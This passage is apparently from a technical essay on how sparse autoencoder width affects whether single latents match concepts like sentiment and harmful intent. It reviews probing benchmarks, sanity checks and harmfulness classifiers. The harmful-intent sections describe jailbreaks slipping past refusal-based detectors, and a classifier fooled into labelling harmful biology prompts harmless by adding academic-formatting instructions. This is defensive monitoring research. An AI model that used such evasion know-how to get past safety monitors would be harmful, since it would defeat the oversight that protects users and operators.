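Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 language tasks allow a broader comparison. *Beyond SAEs* uses them to score latents in two small models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2, at 4, 8 and 16 times the 768 dimensions of the activation vector. L0 rises along with width. The table gives the average AUROC of the best single latent:

| Model and autoencoder | 3,072 latents, L0 32 | 6,144 latents, L0 64 | 12,288 latents, L0 128 |
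|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ReLU | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, ReLU | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2, TopK | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2, BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2, MP-SAE | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Each score is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or less, so most of the rises are probably more than seed noise. Their cause is less clear. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a higher L0 alone would raise the score in this range. The experimenters trained dictionaries at all nine combinations of width and L0 but report probing scores only for the three in the table. Separating the effect of width from that of L0 would take more probing, but no new training.

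Only MP-SAE's score falls as width grows. MP-SAE picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the remaining reconstruction error. It picked only 10 or 32 latents per input during training, but in the tests it continued until it reached the target L0, which was about 128 at the largest width. This difference between training and testing may explain the fall better than width does.

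Ranking latents by the difference in average activation favours those that activate rarely but strongly. *Beyond SAEs* avoids this by first dividing each latent's activations by its average activation when active. The two latents in the earlier example, with activations of 50 and 5, then score 0.2 and 0.9, so the better detector ranks higher.

The scoring step may also have a flaw, because the ranking ignores the sign of the difference and can choose a latent that is mostly active on the examples without the concept. The test then uses that latent's activation directly as evidence for the concept. Unless the experimenters reverse the sign, which they don't mention, a latent that separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.8 in the wrong direction would score 0.2. This would lower the single-latent averages and could affect the comparison between widths if such latents are more common at some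 widths than others.

### One latent and five

Using five latents instead of one improves the scores more than making the dictionary four times wider. For the ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, a logistic classifier on the best five latents has an AUROC 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the best single latent, while the extra width adds 0.01 to 0.03. With TopK on Pythia, five latents reach 0.77 in the narrowest dictionary and 0.80 in the widest. Part of the advantage of five latents may come from the sign problem, since the classifier learns a sign for each latent.

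This comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the full activation vector, so the five-latent score gives only a lower bound on how much a single latent misses. Kantamneni and colleagues do compare latents with ordinary probes, but they use at least 16 latents, so their results don't show the gap for a single latent either.

A single latent could detect a concept imprecisely even when its decoder direction is almost exactly right, because the one-layer encoder computes its activations badly. *Beyond SAEs* measures this on artificial data with 3,072 true features. The decoder directions of a TopK dictionary had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true features, but the latents' activations had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true strengths. Solving for better activations on each input, with the dictionary unchanged, raised the correlation to 0.95.

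The paper's method, ConSDL, has no encoder and solves for the activations on each input, in training and in use. If encoder error were the main obstacle on the 113 real tasks, ConSDL's best single latents should clearly outperform those of other methods. At the largest width, they scored 0.73 on Pythia and 0.74 on GPT-2, about the same as TopK's 0.72 and 0.75. The main obstacle therefore seems to be something other than encoder error, perhaps how the dictionaries divide up the concepts.

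### Splitting without a lower average

ConSDL dictionaries also split more than the others. *Beyond SAEs* measures splitting as the share of latents recurring across seeds in the narrowest dictionary that have at least two counterparts in the widest one. A counterpart is a recurring latent with a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more to the original. The share is 45 to 55 percent for ConSDL, depending on the model, 12 to 37 percent for ReLU, and much less for TopK. These figures include two vision models as well as Pythia and GPT-2.

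One ConSDL latent for plants in Pythia, for instance, corresponds to four latents in the wider dictionary, which respond to subjects such as plant species, crops and flowers. Any two of the four overlap on only 11 to 21 percent of their active tokens. The ReLU dictionaries instead have a plant latent at both widths, and the two latents have nearly the same direction (cosine 0.95).

ConSDL's scores rose with width, from 0.70 to 0.73 on Pythia and from 0.71 to 0.74 on GPT-2, whereas they should have fallen if splitting usually ruined the best single match. One explanation is that many of the 113 concepts are specific enough to gain from narrower latents, which would offset losses on broad concepts. Another is that the broad latent often remains alongside the narrower ones, since a latent with two counterparts may have one that is nearly identical to it. Per-task scores would help decide between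 these explanations, but the published results are averages.

The average score could rise by 0.02 even if a sizeable minority of concepts had a worse match in the wider dictionary, so it is weak evidence about any particular concept. Someone who wants to detect one broad concept needs to see how that concept's own score changes with width.

### Combining activations over a whole text

Most of these tasks label a whole text, but a latent has a separate activation on every token, so the researcher has to combine them. Some ways of combining them favour wide dictionaries. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses each latent's highest activation in the text. This detects concepts that would be missed by reading only the last token, but it gives every latent many chances to produce a false positive.

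Suppose L0 is 60. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, an average latent is active on 0.37 percent of tokens. If tokens were independent, it would be active at least once in 84 percent of 500-token texts. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the figures are 0.09 percent and 37 percent. Counting a text as positive whenever the latent is active anywhere in it could therefore make the wider dictionary look better at detecting concepts in long texts, even if neither dictionary is better on single tokens. A higher activation threshold would reduce the difference.

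Jiang and colleagues used only one width, a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, so their results don't show how the match changes with width. However, the results illustrate how loose a match can be when it relies on written descriptions. In one test, they compared sets of texts that differed in a known way and picked the five latents whose frequency differed most between the sets. A language model then scored how well these latents described the known difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for the tone of an answer. For an "organized" tone, one of the top latents was described as responding to question-and-answer transitions in educational content. That latent may well detect organized answers in this collection, but it would be a poor detector of organized tone in general.

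Public dictionaries may also be missing latents. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, possibly because Goodfire, the company that published the dictionary, had removed many harmful ones. A search for harmfulness in such a dictionary could fail even if training had produced a latent that matched the concept well.

### Dictionaries with random parts

To find out how much of a good score depends on what the dictionary learns, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained dictionaries with three kinds that keep some directions at or near random starting values:

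- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random, and the encoder trains as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but it has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder again trains as usual.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. The probing tasks come from SAEBench and cover people's professions, product categories and sentiment in reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task they picked the latent with the largest difference in average activation and measured how accurately a classifier on that latent did the task. Guessing gives 0.50. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160, averaged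 over three seeds:

| Dictionary | Gemma, layer 12 | Gemma, layer 19 | Llama, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The frozen-encoder dictionaries thus have 62 to 80 percent of the fully trained dictionaries' advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a dictionary's size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept by chance. They present this as a criticism of the tests and say it isn't a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

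Training still helps, as the fully trained dictionary has a higher average than the frozen one in all 30 comparisons across both models, two types of autoencoder and two ways of drawing the random directions. (In one comparison, the frozen dictionary failed to train and scored exactly 0.50.) The difference is statistically significant in 21. The other nine cannot show that the dictionaries are equally good, because there are only three seeds per dictionary and the standard deviations are as high as about 0.05.

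With five latents, the fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.87, and the frozen-encoder ones score 0.73, 0.81 and 0.80. In the two Gemma layers, the gap is wider than with one latent. Korznikov and colleagues call even these gaps modest and take this as evidence against the idea that the latents represent concepts in groups.

### What the random parts leave free

Only the frozen encoder tests how well a latent's activity can match a concept by chance, because a probing score depends on when and how strongly the latent is active, which the encoder determines. In dictionaries with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn useful detectors. Their high scores show that a good detector doesn't need a meaningful decoder direction, but not how much the encoder learned.

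A frozen decoder therefore clearly separates the two kinds of match. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best cosine with a concept direction is only about 0.10. The frozen-decoder dictionary for layer 12 used random directions like these, yet its single-latent accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues didn't compare latents with concept directions, but the decoder cosine would probably have distinguished the two dictionaries much better than probing did.

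The soft-frozen decoder is also less constrained than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in 2,304 dimensions there is practically no chance of any decoder direction being able to reach a given feature exactly, and they describe the permitted changes as vanishingly small. But a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a turn of 37 degrees. Let $d_0$ be a latent's random start and $v$ a concept direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

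$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,v$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Any latent could move this close to any one concept, and 0.6 is not far below the 0.71 of a fully split latent in the dog example.

Stricter limits reduce this room. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the same calculation gives at most 0.31. In Gemma's layer 12, tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, but lowered single-latent accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.64. This again suggests that the decoder direction matters little for probing, as expected if the encoder detects the concept.

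The benchmark tasks may also make dictionaries look better than they are, because language, sentiment and news topic are common properties of text, and common features are the easiest to recover. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data with 3,200 known features. The most common feature was present in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder they trained explained 71 percent of the variance, but the TopK dictionary recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary could therefore do well on the benchmark tasks and still have no latent for most rare concepts.

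### How much extra candidates can add

A rough calculation shows how random encoder directions can do so well, and what happens when there are more of them. Suppose the activation vectors with and without a concept form two round, bell-shaped clouds, with centres $\delta$ standard deviations apart. A direction whose cosine with the line between the centres is $c$ separates the clouds by $c\,\delta$. With equal numbers of examples in each group, its best accuracy and its AUROC are

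$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\delta}{2}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The centres would have to be about 7.3 standard deviations apart for a latent with the chance cosine of 0.10 to match the frozen encoder's accuracy of 0.64 in Gemma's layer 12. A probe along the right direction would then be more than 99.9 percent accurate. A random latent can therefore be moderately accurate on a task that is very easy for a probe. The random direction carries some information about the concept, so it would work on new examples too, and its accuracy isn't just luck with the labels.

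On the 113 tasks, the TopK scores rose from 0.70 to 0.72 on Pythia and from 0.72 to 0.75 on GPT-2. Extra candidates alone could account for half or more of the rise. By the earlier formula for chance cosines, going from 3,072 to 12,288 random directions multiplies the best cosine by 1.08, which would raise an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.715 and one of 0.72 to 0.736. This estimate leaves out any effect of the higher L0.

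This is only an estimate of the effect chance could have. It ignores the activation threshold, which makes a latent exactly zero on most tokens, and trained latents are not independent random directions. A direct test would be to train frozen-encoder dictionaries at several widths with the same L0 and compare them with fully trained ones. If the gap between them grew with width, training would be placing latents closer to the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained only one width per model, so their results can't show whether the gap grows with width.

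## The best width for sentiment and for harmfulness

Benchmark averages can't give the best width for any one concept. Sentiment and harmfulness are useful to compare because their structures differ. Sentiment runs along one direction from negative to positive, while harmfulness covers topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, which have little else in common. In theory, a wide dictionary should therefore weaken the match between a single latent and the concept more for harmfulness than for sentiment. The experiments below test this prediction only indirectly, because none of them includes the score of the best single latent at each width.

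### The sentiment direction

A single direction carries much of the sentiment in small language models, as Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They filled a template for a short film review with an adjective and a verb, either both positive or both negative, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. From these activation vectors they computed a direction in five ways. Two were the difference of means and the logistic probe. The others were:

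- principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation;
- K-means, which sorts the vectors into two clusters without labels and takes the line between their centres;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative review changes the model's answer most.

In the first layer of GPT-2, any two of the five directions had a cosine between 0.73 and 0.99, and none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. The difference-of-means and probe directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. Sadeghi and Becker found a much larger gap between detection and difference-of-means directions in recent models. The template probably explains part of the difference, because its sentences vary in little besides sentiment, and a few dozen adjectives give a probe little data from which to learn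 how unrelated coordinates vary together.

The direction also works on ordinary web text. GPT-4 judged the sentiment of tokens in the top and bottom 0.1 percent along the direction, and its labels matched the direction in 78 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the method. Most tokens in between were neutral. The model also takes context into account. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" start on the negative side and move to the positive side after several layers. In 27 examples of this kind, between 78 and 100 percent of the negated words changed sides. A latent from an early layer would therefore mostly detect positive and negative words, regardless of what the sentence means.

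Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia-1.4B uses the sentiment direction by swapping the component along it between positive and negative film reviews. Swapping along the DAS direction reversed the model's answer in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with about 17 percent for the difference of means and for the probe. Swapping a two- or three-dimensional component, also found with DAS, reversed fewer answers (49.0 and 39.4 percent). This suggests that one dimension is enough, although the larger components may have been overfitted to the template.

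The model also represents sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews by 76 percent, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36 percent. The model apparently uses punctuation to store a summary of the preceding clause. A search limited to activations at words such as "awful" could miss a latent that carries this summary. A wide dictionary might also have separate latents for sentiment at the word and at the comma.

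Sentiment may also involve more than the shared direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event, varying how the descriptions use sentiment, to test whether usage systematically changes the representation. If it does, sentiment has child concepts, and a wide enough dictionary could split it by usage.

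### Two poles need two latents

Let $u$ be the sentiment direction, with length 1, and let $s$ be the sentiment of a token, which is positive, negative or zero. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary normally needs two latents with opposite decoder directions to reconstruct the sentiment:

$$s\,u \;=\; \max(s,0)\,u \;+\; \max(-s,0)\,(-u).$$

One latent could represent both positive and negative sentiment if the decoder bias contained a fixed amount of negative sentiment and the latent added enough positive sentiment to reach the right level. But that latent would also be active on neutral text, which is most text. Sparsity pressure therefore favors two latents, one for each sentiment, because both are inactive on neutral text.

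The split into a positive and a negative latent is therefore not evidence that the dictionary is too wide, but it does limit what one latent can measure. The positive latent is zero on both a neutral text and a furious one, so its activation doesn't distinguish them. A researcher who wants a single score from very negative to very positive has to subtract the negative latent's activation from the positive latent's.

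The choice of labelled examples also affects the cosine. Suppose positive texts have the activation vector $u + p$ and negative texts $-u + n$, where $p$ and $n$ stand for whatever is specific to each pole, and $u$, $p$ and $n$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. A latent along $u + p$ detects positive texts perfectly. Its cosine with the difference of means between positive and neutral texts is 1. The difference between positive and negative texts is $2u + p - n$, and the cosine with that is

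$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.87 .$$

In the example of dogs with two breeds, the latent with a cosine of 0.87 missed half the dogs, but this latent misses nothing. A researcher who sees such a cosine for sentiment should check the latent's recall before concluding that the concept has split.

### What the two structures predict

By the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues, a concept that occurs on a share $f$ of tokens gets its first latent at about $1/f$ live latents. If the concept has $n$ equally common kinds, each occurs on a share $f/n$ and gets its own latent at about $n/f$. A broad latent should then be safest in dictionaries with

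$$\frac{1}{f} \;<\; M_{\text{live}} \;<\; \frac{n}{f} .$$

Suppose, for illustration, that positive sentiment occurs on one token in 100 and harmful requests on one in 100,000, and that each has ten equally common kinds. The safe range is then 100 to 1,000 live latents for sentiment and 100,000 to 1 million for harmful requests. If frequency were all that mattered, sentiment would already have split in nearly every public dictionary, while harmfulness would need a large dictionary.

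However, the sentiment latent should be less likely to split because sentiment varies in strength within each topic. A film review can be mildly or extremely positive, and so can a restaurant review. As in the earlier example of a parent and its children, this independent variation favours a separate broad latent. The degree of harm depends more on the topic. A request for a nerve agent, for example, is always very harmful. A request also usually concerns only one harmful topic, and when only one child is active per input, a broad latent has no advantage over split ones.

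Harmful intent complicates this, because most topics also occur in harmless text. News reports discuss weapons, and banks warn customers about fraud. Topic and intent therefore vary separately to some extent, and this is one of the conditions under which Peng and colleagues expect a wide dictionary to keep separate latents. But sparsity can still favour combined latents, as the example of colours and shapes shows. Whether a wide dictionary has a general latent for harmful intent may therefore depend more on how many latents can be active at once than on its width.

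| | One pole of sentiment | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in ordinary text | High | Low |
| Width at which a broad latent first appears | Small | Larger |
| What the strength depends on | Varies within every subject | Mostly the topic |
| Predicted F1 beyond the best width | Slow decline, with weak activation on some cases | Faster decline, with whole topics missing |

All of these are predictions, and they stretch the frequency rule beyond the one-word names on which it rests.

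### Star ratings from 3,072 to 196,608 latents

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* includes a width sweep for a concept close to sentiment, the star rating of Yelp reviews. The experimenters split the reviews into sentences, gave each sentence its review's rating, and turned the sentences into embeddings of 1,536 numbers. They then trained ReLU and TopK dictionaries at seven widths, from 2 to 128 times the embedding size.

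For each rating, they ranked the latents by F1 and combined up to 20 of the best by requiring all of them to be active. In a ReLU dictionary with 24,576 latents, the best single latent for 1-star sentences had an F1 of 0.541, and a combination of three had an F1 of 0.590.

This score is low for a concept at the end of the sentiment scale, partly because of the labels. A neutral sentence such as "We arrived at noon" counts as a 1-star sentence if it comes from a 1-star review. No classifier could recognise such sentences from their content, so the F1 probably understates how well the latent detects negative sentiment.

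The experimenters counted a sentence as detected only when all the combined latents were active. Requiring more latents can only remove detections, so it helps when a latent is too broad, by removing false alarms, but it adds misses when a concept is split across latents. For example, if five latents each covered a different fifth of the 1-star sentences, the combination would detect none of them, whereas counting a sentence when any of the five was active would detect them all. The rise from 0.541 to 0.590 therefore suggests that false alarms were a substantial part of the problem in this dictionary. It doesn't rule out splitting, since a latent can have both false alarms and misses.

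Ratings in the middle of the scale pose a different problem. If ratings lie in order along one direction, one boundary can separate 1-star sentences from the rest, but 4-star sentences need a boundary on each side. At any width, a single ReLU latent's active region has only one flat boundary. A latent that is active on everything above three stars also includes the 5-star sentences, so if there are equal numbers of 4-star and 5-star sentences, its F1 for four stars is at most 0.67. Consistent with this, a linear classifier made the fewest errors on 1-star sentences and the most on 4-star sentences.

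A TopK latent is less restricted than a ReLU latent, since competition from other latents can switch it off on part of its range. The experiments covered 15 concepts, made up of the five star ratings and ten image classes. In ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several latents. Across both types of dictionary, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single TopK latent.

L0, the number of active latents, had a clearer effect than width on how many latents a rating needed. In the TopK dictionaries for Yelp, L0 accounted for 81 percent of the variation in this number, after a correction for the number of groups, and width accounted for essentially none. In the ReLU dictionaries, L0 accounted for 27 percent and width for 10 percent. But the comparison favours L0, because the experimenters varied L0 in TopK from 2 to 15,000 and width only 64-fold. At similar L0, wider ReLU dictionaries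 tended to need fewer latents, with an average rank correlation of −0.40. The standard deviation was 0.70, so some of the correlations must have been positive.

A rating that needs fewer latents may still have a low F1, so these statistics don't identify the best width for a single latent. The paper shows F1 at each width only in plots. The Yelp results give no reason to prefer a particular width for sentiment, but they give some reason to try several values of L0 before changing the width.

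### Harmful content, harmful intent and refusal

People use "harmful" for several things that a model may represent separately. A text can contain harmful content, a user can have a harmful intent, and a model can refuse to answer. The three often occur together, but carefully chosen prompts separate them:

| Prompt | Harmful content | Harmful intent | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for bomb-making instructions | Yes | Yes | Usually |
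| The same request with a successful jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No |
| "How many words are in the following text?", followed by the request | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | No | No | Occasionally |

A jailbreak is an addition to a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. If a researcher derives a "harmfulness direction" by comparing refused prompts with answered ones, jailbroken requests count as harmless, and harmless requests that the model refused count as harmful.

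Confusing refusal with harmful intent can lead to large errors even when a latent tracks refusal perfectly. Suppose jailbreaks succeed on 30 percent of harmful requests, the model refuses 10 percent of harmless ones, and the test set has equal numbers of both. A latent that is active exactly when the model refuses has an F1 of 1 for refusal, but for harmful intent its F1 is only 0.78 and its AUROC is 0.80. The harmful requests it misses are the successful jailbreaks, which a monitor most needs to catch.

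The three concepts may have different best widths too. Harmful content has the most obvious subdivisions, one for each topic. Refusal probably has fewer, because a model tends to refuse requests about weapons and fraud in similar words. In a very wide dictionary, a refusal latent could remain intact after a harmful-content latent has split, and a search for harmful intent might return the refusal latent instead. This is again a prediction from the structure of the concepts.

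Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, so a latent that is active on text about deception doesn't necessarily show that the model is deceiving anyone.

### Safety-related latents at 1 million and 34 million

Templeton and colleagues published safety-related latents for Claude 3 Sonnet from dictionaries of different widths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, takes 22 latents from the dictionary of 1 million, looks for related latents from the dictionary of 34 million, and finds that 7 reappear in some form and 15 do not. It concludes that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features, and that whether a dictionary contains an important latent may depend on the random seed.

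The tally compares published lists, so it is weak evidence about the dictionaries themselves. The larger dictionary has about 12 million live latents, and nobody could list all the safety-related ones. A latent for backdoors in code could easily exist there without appearing among the published examples. The count of 7 out of 22 is therefore closer to a lower limit on how many reappear, and even that depends on which descriptions count as related in the commentary.

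A counterpart may be missing because the broad latent split into narrower ones, because it has gaps that made it less noticeable, or because a different seed produced a different latent. A fair test would run the texts that activate each of the 22 latents through the larger dictionary and look for latents active on the same tokens. It would also need a second dictionary of 1 million latents, trained from another seed, to show how many of the 22 disappear when only the seed changes. Outside researchers can't easily do this because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary.

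### Detecting harmful intent with one latent

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of a single latent for harmfulness. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that no single latent detected harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model, as well as a linear probe did. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not a jailbreak got the model to comply.

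The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts had added jailbreaks. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as requests to count the words in a harmful text. A separate set of 3,850 examples came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless transformations that were not in the training set, to test whether a detector still works on unfamiliar prompts.

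A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The results for latents were worse:

- A single latent could not fit even the training set, and did much worse than the probe.
- Five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 could fit the training set, but they still did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.
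- Further training of the dictionaries on chat data closed about half the gap. The best single latents then came close to the probe in some cases.

Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they used each latent's highest activation in the prompt or its activation at the marker that closes the user's turn. The model seems to gather the information about intent at that marker. Two ways of choosing the latents also gave similar results, so a poor ranking method probably did not cause the failure.

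Missing information is also an unlikely cause. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction scored only about 0.001 lower than a probe on the original activations on the training examples, and about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts. So on the training examples, the latents together preserve nearly everything the probe needs, although no single latent contains enough of it. This could happen if harmful intent had split by topic, or if the dictionary never had a latent for harmful intent and a probe had to assemble the concept from latents for danger, violence and the style of jailbreaks.

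Comparing widths could help distinguish between these explanations. If splitting is the cause, a narrower dictionary should have a better single latent, at least down to the width where the concept is too rare to have its own latent. If the model has no single feature for harmful intent, the best latent should be poor at every width. Smith and colleagues discuss the effects of L0 and training data but don't break down their conclusions by width.

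Training on chat data exposes the autoencoder to more requests, including harmful ones, so harmfulness should be more likely to get its own latent. But adding the labelled prompts to the training mix, which makes harmful requests still more frequent, had no significant further effect. Frequency alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement from chat data, although noise between training runs could have hidden a small effect.

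Smith and colleagues consider several causes without choosing between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model, or it may be such a function but the dictionaries fail to learn it cleanly. It might also be a vague category that depends on the labelers' values, but then it would be surprising that the probe is nearly perfect on unfamiliar datasets.

One reader of the report objected that the model may have its own, slightly different concept of harm. A latent for that concept would describe the model correctly but still score lower than a probe that learned the benchmark's definition. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it refuses, which would be a fairer test of how well a latent describes the model. But this test would not help someone who wants to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

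A single-latent search can also go wrong simply because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in format. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets. Smith and colleagues noticed this by reading the latent's examples, and then removed such differences in format. Otherwise, a wider dictionary could have appeared to match harmfulness better only because it had a more precise latent for punctuation.

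### Classifiers for biological weapons

Harmfulness divides further within a single topic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on dictionary latents to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They used one dictionary for an 18-layer language model and another, with 1 million latents, for Claude 3 Sonnet. They describe the work as preliminary.

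Most of the classifiers draw on many latents, but one simple decision tree uses only three, which respond to mentions of dangerous pathogens, ways of aerosolizing a substance, and ways of keeping a pathogen alive. The thresholds are close to zero, so the tree mostly checks whether each latent is active. None of the three latents alone represents "harmful request about biology". A scientist might write about any one of these topics, but the combination suggests a weapon. For a concept like this, a wider dictionary might provide more precise components but never a single latent for the whole concept.

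The mix of training text may matter as much as the width. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that training dictionaries on extra biology text improved the classifiers on every test set except the one with prompts written by people. If biology made up 1 percent of ordinary text, raising its share to 90 percent would make each biology concept 90 times as frequent. By the frequency rule, a dictionary of 1 million latents would then contain biology latents that would otherwise require about 90 million. That should help a classifier that combines many latents, but for someone looking for one broad latent, it could have the same drawback as a much wider dictionary, because narrow concepts become common enough to split off.

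For classifiers that used many latents, the results were more favourable to latents than those of Smith and colleagues. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded, for example in base64, a classifier on latents from a dictionary trained on text that was 90 percent biology had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier on the original activations. On the prompts written by people, the classifier on the original activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. The two groups studied different tasks, and the biology classifiers could use a latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helped on most of the artificial test sets.

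The biology classifiers also relied on latents unrelated to harm. One with a large negative weight was active on instructions for academic formatting, which mostly appeared with harmless prompts in the artificial data. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, and the classifier then labeled almost all of them harmless. The classifier on the original activations made the same mistake. A monitor based on one real harmfulness latent would avoid this weakness, provided that formatting doesn't affect the latent's own activation, which remains a reason to look for such a latent.

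### What the cosine at each width could show

None of the experiments in this section reports the cosine between the best latent and a sentiment or harmfulness direction at each width. For sentiment, these cosines would be of limited use unless they differed greatly between widths, because the sentiment direction itself is uncertain. Two of the directions Tigges and colleagues found had a cosine of 0.73 with each other, so no latent could have a cosine above 0.93 with both. An increase from 0.85 to 0.88 between two widths could become a decrease if the researcher used another method to find the direction.

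A high cosine would also be weak evidence that a latent has few gaps. In the earlier example of ten dog breeds, each split latent had a cosine of 0.74 with the concept direction but an F1 of 0.18. Harmfulness could split in the same way into ten equally common topics, and sentiment into ten review subjects.

For harmful intent, the cosine would be most useful together with F1, because the two could distinguish the possible reasons for Smith and colleagues' result:

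| Best cosine as width grows | Best F1 as width grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls | The concept splits, and each latent keeps the shared direction |
| Stays near the baseline | Stays low | No latent represents the concept at any tested width |
| Rises | Rises | The narrower dictionaries had no room for the concept |
| Rises | Falls | A mixed latent becomes purer but covers fewer cases |

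The baseline is again the cosine with unrelated latents in the same dictionary. The comparison would also need several values of L0 at each width. With only one value, a fall in F1 in a wider dictionary could simply mean that too few latents were active to represent both the harmful intent and the topic of a request.

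## Matching a concept to several latents or to nested dictionaries

A dictionary may still represent a concept even if the best single latent is a poor match at every width. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues closed most of the gap to a linear probe by using five or more latents. Researchers can look for a group of latents that together cover the concept, or rebuild the concept direction from several decoder directions. They can also train the dictionary differently so that it keeps broad latents as its width increases.

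### Greedy matching with a logical OR

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match groups of latents to labelled attributes of images. They treat each latent as on or off, and count a group as on if any of its latents is on (a logical OR). This suits a split concept, because each latent has to cover only some of the concept's cases. Unlike $k$-sparse probing, the method has no weights to fit.

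The procedure builds the group one latent at a time:

1. Start with an empty group and list all the examples that have the concept.
2. Score every latent as a detector of the listed examples, and pick the best.
3. Add this latent if it raises the group's F1 for the whole concept. Otherwise stop.
4. Remove the examples it covers from the list and return to step 2, until the group has reached its maximum size (three by default).

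The score in step 2 is a variant of F1,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP},$$

with $\beta = 0.5$, so a missed example counts a quarter as much as a false alarm. Later members can cover a missed example, but adding members can never remove a false alarm.

For example, suppose that 10 of 30 images show a striped bird, and number these 1 to 10. The dictionary has four relevant latents:

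| Latent | Striped images on which it is active | False alarms | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| B | 1–5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 7–9 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| D | 1–10 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The procedure picks A first, which leaves images 7 to 10. On these, C scores 0.75 and D only 0.29, because images 1 to 6 now count as false alarms for D. Adding C raises the group's F1 from 0.75 to 0.90. Only D is active on the last image, but adding D would lower the group's F1 to 0.77 (if C's false alarm is also one of D's six), so the procedure stops with A and C.

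Taking the two latents with the highest F0.5 would give A and B, and the F1 would stay at 0.75 because B covers nothing new. With $\beta = 1$, the procedure would pick D and stop at 0.77. Redundancy also matters in real dictionaries. In one dictionary of 256 latents, Klotz and colleagues scored 0.34 with greedily chosen groups of up to ten latents, but 0.08 with the ten latents that had the highest individual F1.

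### Correcting for chance

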